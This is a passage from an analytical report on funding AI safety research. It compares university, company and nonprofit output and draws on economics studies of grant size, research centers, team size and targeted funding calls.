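The most direct comparison of universities and companies is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It compares Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues counted papers on making models safer or more reliable, before or after release. The universities published about twice as many as the companies. When the researchers credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, the universities' lead narrowed to 438 papers against 255.

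The order reverses for citations, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each having far more for safety work than any of the six universities. The gap may be even wider, because the data omit the roughly 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper on human feedback. Companies can test ideas on widely used models, which attracts citations whether or not the ideas are better. ETO found a similar pattern with its broader definition. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers of articles, but Google came first for highly cited articles.

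*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted far fewer company papers because it included only those on the companies' own websites or with a company researcher as first author. This choice affects the count because so many papers have authors from more than one sector. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits, and universities including MIT and Northeastern, so it could count for any of the three sectors. Its authors include David Bau and Daniel Murfet, who was then at the University of Melbourne and has since moved to Resolution.

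Strauss's comparison leaves out nonprofits, but the conference count includes them. The MATS fellowship led the most papers, with 48, followed by Bengio's institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's number is probably too high, because the classifier applied a looser standard to organizations that aren't companies. Company researchers evidently also help with many papers that other organizations lead. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, more than any other organization, while OpenAI has at least one on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

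This count doesn't give a total for universities, but only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with readable text had a link to a safety organization or funder on its list. Most of the rest probably came from ordinary university departments. If so, universities still produce most safety papers at the main conferences, and specialist donors fund a small part of them.

The share of safety papers linked to a listed organization or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. A donor could take this as a success, since the field no longer depends on a few supporters. But many researchers would have turned to safety after ChatGPT anyway, and the count can't separate the two explanations.

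Universities also seem to connect the field. *What holds AI safety together* maps coauthorship among 1,815 researchers across 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Elite universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but worked more among themselves. The papers were a personal selection, partly from the reading list of Berkeley's CHAI, which could overstate the importance of Berkeley and its collaborators. The paper also acknowledges that fellowship participants may list their university as their affiliation when a nonprofit organized the research.

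Strauss and colleagues think concern about existential risk has drawn attention away from the harms of AI products already in use, and they name CHAI as one of the centers through which that concern entered academia. They give no data for this claim. If they are right, CHAI changed what academics study, as Open Philanthropy wanted, although Strauss and colleagues regret the change.

### Where the students went

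It is hard to calculate what share of the 15 former doctoral students CHAI lists work on AI safety. At least six clearly do, five at nonprofits concerned with it and Hadfield-Menell at MIT. Most of the others are at companies or universities, and we can't tell from an employer's name what somebody does there. The share could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

There is less information about the separately funded labs. He He's three doctoral graduates of 2024 all joined AI companies, but three people from one lab can't represent two dozen labs. Many of the relevant students haven't finished, since a five-year doctorate started in the fall of 2022, when the first grants were new, would end in 2027.

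Counting graduates would also miss some of the people who matter most. In the co-authorship study, fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of those who did the most to connect different groups. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career rather than leaving university for their first job. Bowman's move from NYU to Anthropic, for example, may have created a link between the two.

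The MATS fellowship has a much more impressive figure, reporting that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, which Coefficient Giving repeats. Berger used MATS, rather than a university lab, as his main example of a successful early AI grant. MATS began in 2019 as a students' side project with $250,000, and its first group had five fellows.

The surveys behind such figures cover only the people who reply. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs, or 46%, responded to its survey. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they made up 78% of respondents, or about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. Independent research can also mean a short grant rather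 than a steady job.

The figure was lower for a later group. About five months after the program's spring 2024 extension phase, 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some related work, according to MATS. Some of the others may have found jobs since. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. The share working at AI safety organizations is 50 to 80% or more in the survey's summary, but 83 to 100% for each recent group in its table, and some of those groups had as few as four respondents.

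Selection would inflate the figure even if everyone replied. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program, and MATS made about 120 offers. In its largest-scale scoring, for applicants who want to run experiments, research skills count for half the score. MATS lowers that half by 15% for people from a neighboring field and by 40% for people from a distant one. This is a sensible way to find fellows who will do well, but it also favors those who were already closest to a career in AI safety. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which means many were strongly committed before they arrived.

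Of the MATS alumni asked about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining the two answers may overstate the program's effect, since "possibly" is a weak claim. A better test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed an offer. MATS has plenty of these applicants, since about 600 people reached the final stage for 2026.

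The same caution applies to doctoral students, because Berkeley and MIT choose from very strong applicants, many of whom would have had good careers in another lab. Some people also appear in the results of both a university and a fellowship. One MATS alumnus returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London to develop an idea from the fellowship, and another reported that their adviser was planning a course on AI safety. The university and the fellowship could each reasonably claim credit for either outcome.

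### How much might one grant add?

A rough calculation shows how much a grant's estimated effect depends on what would have happened without the money. Suppose a professor receives the average 2022 award of $692,000, and the lab publishes 10 safety papers that credit it, then 12 more over the next few years with other funding. The paper counts are assumptions.

Let *a* be the share of the 10 papers that would have appeared anyway, and *r* the share of the 12 later papers that exist only because the grant got the lab started. The grant then added 10 × (1 − *a*) + 12 × *r* papers.

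| | Established safety lab | Lab with some interest already | Professor new to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited papers that would have appeared anyway (*a*) | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Later papers due to the grant (*r*) | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Papers added | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Cost per added paper | $346,000 | $86,500 | $41,000 |

The cost per added paper varies by a factor of more than eight, although the lab's publication list is the same in every case. It would vary further depending on what the students would have done without the grant. If they would have written four safety papers in other labs, the grant in the middle case added only four papers instead of eight, at $173,000 each.

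Dividing the award by the ten credited papers gives $69,200 per paper. The same calculation for CHAI gives a little under $80,000, based on more than 30 papers a year and about $2.4 million a year from Open Philanthropy. The lab's figure rests on an invented publication count, and CHAI's includes papers by affiliates at other universities. Neither figure accounts for work that would have happened without the funding, and correcting for that could easily change the figures by more than any real difference between the models.

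The calculation also gives every paper equal weight. A benchmark that other labs adopt may be worth more than a dozen papers nobody uses, and it may take longer to write.

Open Philanthropy should be able to narrow the range, because the 2021 call required regular progress reports. Those reports could show which projects depended on the money and which went ahead with other support. Outsiders could start by using the public conference data to compare what each recipient published before and after April 2022. But safety papers at these conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 999 in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026, so a professor's output could have tripled even without the grant.

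## What studies of science funding say about centers and small grants

AI safety donors haven't published enough to show what their grants added. Economists have come closer to measuring this in other sciences, especially biomedicine, where government agencies have kept detailed records for decades. Few of their studies directly compare centers with separate labs, but economists have tested several assumptions behind each model.

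### Do larger grants produce proportionally more?

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined whether a funder should give a few big grants or many small ones. The study covered 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who held grants from a Canadian government council. It compared each researcher's grant money over four years with the papers they published in roughly the same period and the citations those papers received.

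Their formula is I = aF^b, where I is a researcher's impact, F is the grant money, and a and b are constants they estimated from the data. If b is 1, twice the money brings twice the impact. If b is below 1, returns diminish. If b is above 1, the formula would favor large grants, which could happen if people in a big group make one another more productive.

| Estimates of b | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
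|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Eleven of the 12 estimates are below 1, but only seven differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain. The three estimates for total citations are not among those seven, so returns may not diminish on that measure. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

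Fortin and Currie estimate that two researchers with half the money each would produce 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher with all of it. They also estimate that the single researcher's best paper would receive 14% fewer citations, on average, than the pair's best. Researchers' output varies so much for reasons unrelated to their budgets that funding a second person is worth more than doubling the first person's grant.

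The main weakness is that the council did not assign grants at random. If it gave more money to researchers with better records, some of the apparent effect of money is due to talent, and returns diminish even faster than the estimates suggest. Fortin and Currie's comparison of researchers with their own earlier records points that way, since those whose grants had grown did not publish more on average.

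Missing information about other funding could bias the result in the opposite direction, by making extra grant money look less productive than it was. If every lab had $100,000 from other donors, doubling a $50,000 grant would raise the lab's budget by only a third. Fortin and Currie argued that the missing information would change their conclusions only if people with large grants had less money from elsewhere, but this bias can arise even when everyone has the same amount. Most professors who receive AI safety grants have other funding too.

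The grants in the study were also small, all far below $700,000 a year. An earlier analysis found that the output of scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, leveled off around that amount. CHAI's renewal, at about $2.4 million a year, was well outside the range that Fortin and Currie could test. They also left out the training of students, which they thought probably does track funding closely. AI safety donors have often valued that training as much as papers.

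### One grant of $12 million or twenty of $600,000

Suppose a professor's research output equals the square root of their funding in millions of dollars, so b is 0.5, near the middle of the Canadian range. One professor with $12 million would produce √12, or about 3.5 units of research. Twenty professors with $600,000 each would produce 20 × √0.6, or about 15.5 units, which is about 4.5 times as much from the same total funding.

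This comparison understates a center's output, because one professor doesn't spend all of its money. CHAI reported nine faculty investigators. If nine professors shared the $12 million equally, they would produce 9 × √(12/9), or about 10.4 units, and the twenty separate labs would produce only about 1.5 times as much. A center that divided the money equally among twenty professors would match the twenty labs, because output in this calculation depends on how many professors share the money.

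Now suppose a lab must pay a fixed cost, C, for computing and an engineer before it can begin research. Each of the twenty labs pays C from its own grant, while the center pays it once. The labs produce 20 × √(0.6 − C), and the nine-professor center produces 3 × √(12 − C).

| Fixed cost | Twenty separate labs | Center with nine professors | Twenty labs sharing one setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
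| $200,000 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| $400,000 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| $500,000 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 15.2 |

The center produces more than the small grants once the fixed cost passes about $338,000, or 56% of each small grant. If all the center's output depended on one professor, the fixed cost would have to reach about $571,000, or 95% of each grant.

The last column shows the results if the donor buys one setup for all twenty labs to share. The labs then beat the center at every fixed cost in the table, because the saving comes from sharing equipment rather than from being at the same institution. Schmidt Sciences and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative already give labs some help of this kind. In practice, a setup for twenty labs would cost more than a setup for one, and someone would have to decide whose experiment runs first.

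If the labs can't share, the donor should make fewer and larger grants. A budget T pays for T/f grants of size f, and each produces (f − C)^b. Total output is highest when f = C/(1 − b), which is twice the fixed cost C if b is 0.5. With a fixed cost of $300,000, the best grant would then be $600,000. If b is 0.84, the estimate for chemistry papers, it would be about $1.9 million.

Computing could push the figure higher, but only part of a computing budget is a fixed cost, because most projects can run a smaller version of an experiment. If Jacob Steinhardt's research at Berkeley couldn't run on less than his computing grant of almost $2.6 million, the total grant under the square-root rule would be about $5.2 million, a little above the $5 million figure in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call.

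### Evaluations of research centers

The Danish National Research Foundation has funded "centers of excellence" since 1993, usually for ten years each. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) examined 57 of them. More than a quarter of the centers' papers were among the 10% most cited, though about one center in eight did no better than the international average.

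Performance rose with grant size but seemed to reach a peak. Over the grant period, performance improved among the smaller half of the centers and declined in the largest. The centers also attracted a good deal of money from other funders. Most of the staff they hired with it were early in their careers, so a center can help train many more people than its first donor pays for.

Bloch and colleagues had no comparison group, and the foundation picks some of the country's best researchers, who would probably have published highly cited work anyway. Sinkjær, a co-author, also worked for the foundation. The centers' papers did best in the first year, when many of the results must have come from research that started earlier. CHAI's record has the same problem, because work on assistance games began before the center did.

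A Japanese evaluation that Bloch and colleagues describe had a better design because it followed members of a national centers program and a control group before and after the grants, in eight fields. Publications rose significantly in four fields and citations in three, including information sciences, the closest of the eight to AI. Citations fell in mathematics and physics. The information sciences result is encouraging for a center in computer science, but the results in other fields suggest that setting up a center does not guarantee better research.

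*Influencing scientists' collaboration and productivity patterns through new institutions* (Ponomariov and Boardman, 2010) tracked the publications of researchers affiliated with a large, established university center. Affiliation increased their productivity and led to more work with other disciplines, institutions and sectors. But the study covered only one center, which had lasted long enough to be studied, and people who join a center may already be planning to collaborate more.

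Research groups of every kind may need a minimum size. According to Bloch and colleagues, earlier studies generally put it at about five to eight members and found no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. The average award in Open Philanthropy's April 2022 round would support a group of only four or five, including the professor. Most such labs have other money, so few are that small, but a donor that halved the awards might lose more than half of the benefit.

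*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review from January 2025, covers two arguments for concentrating money that don't depend on shared equipment or a minimum size: scientists' output is very unequal, and past performance predicts future performance well. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers' impact persisted from one period to the next, but they saw no sign that giving researchers more money increased their impact. Their findings therefore support choosing people carefully rather than continuing to increase their budgets.

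### Large and small teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, provide the best-known argument for small groups. They analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects and published the final version in *Nature* in 2019. Their measure of disruption depends on how later researchers cite a paper:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

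N_F counts later papers that cite the study but none of its references, N_B counts those that cite both, and N_R counts those that cite only the references. A score near 1 means the study has replaced the work it drew on, and a score near −1 means it has developed that work.

Wu and colleagues found that the average disruption of papers fell by 70% as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers the same scientist had written with teams of different sizes.

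Wu and colleagues warned against taking this as a reason to fund small labs, because among papers that credited major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. The researchers suggested that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that a small team loses its freedom to change direction once it has promised a funder particular results.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie challenged the finding itself, arguing in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the small-team advantage comes largely from the length of reference lists. Suppose that 100 later papers cite a study or its references, with 40 citing only the study, 20 citing both and 40 citing only the references. The study's disruption score is 0.2. If the study had cited a few more sources, 15 of the 40 papers that cite only the study might also cite one of those sources and so count as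 citing both. The score would then drop to −0.1, although the discovery would be the same.

Larger teams cite more sources, which lowers their disruption scores. Using data on about 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length. Disruption then rose with team size. They got the same result with a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

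Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Lingfei Wu was the first author of the original study. The three object that the new measure gives an obscure reference as much weight as a famous one, and that almost any successful paper will overshadow its obscure references. They cite a Nobel-winning physics paper from 1995 that extended another group's discovery, which scores −0.55 on the original measure and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original measure classes as developing earlier work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

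Lin and colleagues also examined 9.4 million articles and compared papers with equally long reference lists. Papers with several authors were still more likely to be among the 5% that most strongly developed existing work. This result supports their claim about large teams, but it doesn't directly test whether small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers.

The outcome of this dispute matters less to AI safety donors than it might seem, because the number of authors on a paper has little to do with the size of the grant. *Using bibliometrics to evaluate outcomes and influence of translational biomedical research centers* (Bragg, Marchand and colleagues, 2021) found that 485 researchers and collaborators connected with one American center had produced 157 papers in small teams. CHAI's off-switch paper had four authors, while a 2023 survey of human feedback, written by researchers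 from many separate labs, had 32.

### Freedom and named topics

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of supporting established scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives scientists long-term support and freedom to experiment, and tolerates early failures. NIH mostly pays for defined projects and reviews them sooner. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants, and were more likely to explore new topics.

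The study's main weakness is that the institute chose people it expected to do exceptionally well, and statistical matching can't account for everything its reviewers noticed. The institute also funded them generously, so some of the benefit may have come from the money rather than from time or freedom. The study supports longer grants for good researchers, but a funder can give those to a separate lab as easily as to a center.

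Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School studied the opposite approach, in which the funder names the topic. NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow subject, such as brain tumors in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

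This is probably the best evidence on calls for proposals, because the comparison comes close to a lottery. Myers's estimate of the cost of changing a scientist's direction is less certain. He inferred it from which scientists entered which competitions, given the money on offer and how close the topic was to their earlier work. He estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%. A 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead put the cost at an extra $1 million a year for a change of one standard deviation.

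The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to a scientist's earlier work did far more to attract applicants than the size of the budget. Being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Four million dollars is nearly six times the average award in Open Philanthropy's April 2022 round. If changing a professor's interests costs a similar amount in AI, the round would have changed few professors' interests and mainly expanded work that recipients already wanted to do. The histories of the labs at MIT, Cambridge and NYU fit this fairly well.

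A small change of topic may cost much less in computer science than in biology. A biologist who switches diseases may need new equipment, new samples and years of learning. A professor who already trains language models can study whether they deceive people with mostly the same tools. Interest in AI safety was also rising quickly, so many professors may have needed little encouragement. Students and new professors should be cheaper still to attract because they have less invested in another subject, which favors fellowships and start-up packages.

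Targeted calls may still be worth their high price. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the published version of Myers's study, finds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. A donor can benefit from attracting good people who already work on neighboring problems, even if almost nobody switches from more distant ones.

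### When a leading scientist is gone

Centers often depend on a well-known leader, as CHAI depends on Stuart Russell. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measures what such people contribute by examining 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. It covers 5,267 pairings of these scientists with coauthors on medical school faculties, and compares the coauthors with similar researchers who had not lost a leading collaborator. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

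Coauthors who worked on the most closely related topics lost more. Those whose late colleague had good connections at NIH lost no more than others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that coauthors mainly lost ideas rather than contacts or influence.

The study's design is unusually strong because deaths like these are unrelated to how a collaborator's career was going. But it measures the effect only on faculty colleagues, not on trainees. Russell supervises or mentors most of CHAI's research fellows, so his departure could reduce their output by far more than 8%. Students in a one-professor lab would face a similar risk.

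A leader's presence can also discourage outsiders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examines the subfields of 452 life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those subfields, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average, and a disproportionate share of these new papers became highly cited. A flagship center might discourage rivals in the same way if its leader dominates a subject. CHAI shows little sign of having done this, since most AI safety papers now come from elsewhere.

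### How far AI safety resembles biomedicine

Each study depends on conditions that may not hold in AI safety. The square-root calculation, for example, assumes that the twentieth professor is as good as the first, which was doubtful in 2016. Even with no fixed costs, the 20 labs would have beaten the nine-professor center only if at least 14 of them had produced useful work on AI safety. Good applicants were no longer scarce by 2025, so diminishing returns are a stronger argument for separate labs now than when CHAI opened.

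More grants also mean more paperwork. In a 2018 survey cited by Scientific American, researchers reported spending over 40% of their time on administrative work. AI safety donors ask for much less paperwork than NIH does, so their own staff, rather than the labs, do much of the work of running many small grants.

Computing is the biggest gap in the evidence, and there is no clear answer for computer science in three of the main studies on size. Fortin and Currie studied grants for operating expenses in fields that need little computing. Bloch and colleagues excluded Denmark's computer science centers because the databases cover conference papers poorly. Wu and colleagues' data on papers had the same problem, and computing was one of the few fields where the pattern they found did not hold consistently.

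A lab can rent a small part of a computing cluster for a few days, which is harder to do with a telescope. A professor who studies small models may have almost no fixed costs, while one who trains large models may need a multimillion-dollar grant or a partner. Hiring an experienced engineer for a fifth of their time is harder than renting part of a cluster, so sharing staff may be a better reason for labs to collaborate than sharing computers.

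Wu and colleagues found that papers by small teams often take much longer to be recognized. Their index of delayed attention was four times as high for papers by one or two people as for papers by ten. A donor who expects extremely capable AI within a few years will gain little from an idea that others notice after a decade, or from a student who graduates in 2032. That donor also has less reason to worry that the effects Myers found faded after four or five years. But a short horizon doesn't necessarily favor a center, because a new one takes time to set up, as CHAI did, and an existing lab can start sooner.

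In most sciences, a larger grant lets a professor hire more people at roughly the same pay. In AI, where universities compete with companies for staff, some of the extra money may go to raising salaries so that people don't leave, without making the lab any larger. Returns would then diminish faster, unless the higher pay keeps someone the lab couldn't replace. None of these studies tested this effect, and it is the main uncertainty about applying their results to nonprofits like Resolution, which plans to pay far more than universities do.

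A move to a company also differs from a death. When Sam Bowman left NYU for Anthropic, his colleagues did not lose his ideas completely, but prospective students lost the chance to work with him. The 5 to 8% decline may therefore overstate the damage to colleagues and understate the damage to the next generation of researchers.

### Which findings survive

Myers's finding that funding calls mainly attract people who already work on related subjects is the most likely to hold in AI safety. The study behind it was well designed, and specialization makes it hard to change fields in any science. His $4 million price should not be applied to AI. Donors can expect a list of topics to bring in researchers from adjacent subjects, but should be skeptical of claims that a modest grant turned an established professor toward safety.

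Diminishing returns are a reasonable starting assumption for a single professor's budget, although nobody knows the right value of b for AI. That is a reason not to give one lab many times the usual amount unless its experiments require it. It is a much weaker reason not to fund a center that divides its money among many professors. Evaluations of centers provide only modest evidence that they help, and the Danish results suggest that the largest centers may be too large.

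The research on lost leaders supports funding several people with different ideas, in a center or outside one. The exact percentages depend too much on medical schools to apply to AI safety labs. Donors should set aside only the finding on team size for now, because its critics dispute even the direction of the effect.

Myers's method could work for AI safety even where his numbers don't apply. NIH's budget limits left some good proposals unfunded, which gave him a fair comparison group. If Coefficient Giving identified the proposals it set aside in 2025 mainly because it lacked staff time, researchers could compare those applicants with the professors who received grants and estimate what a lab grant changes in AI safety.
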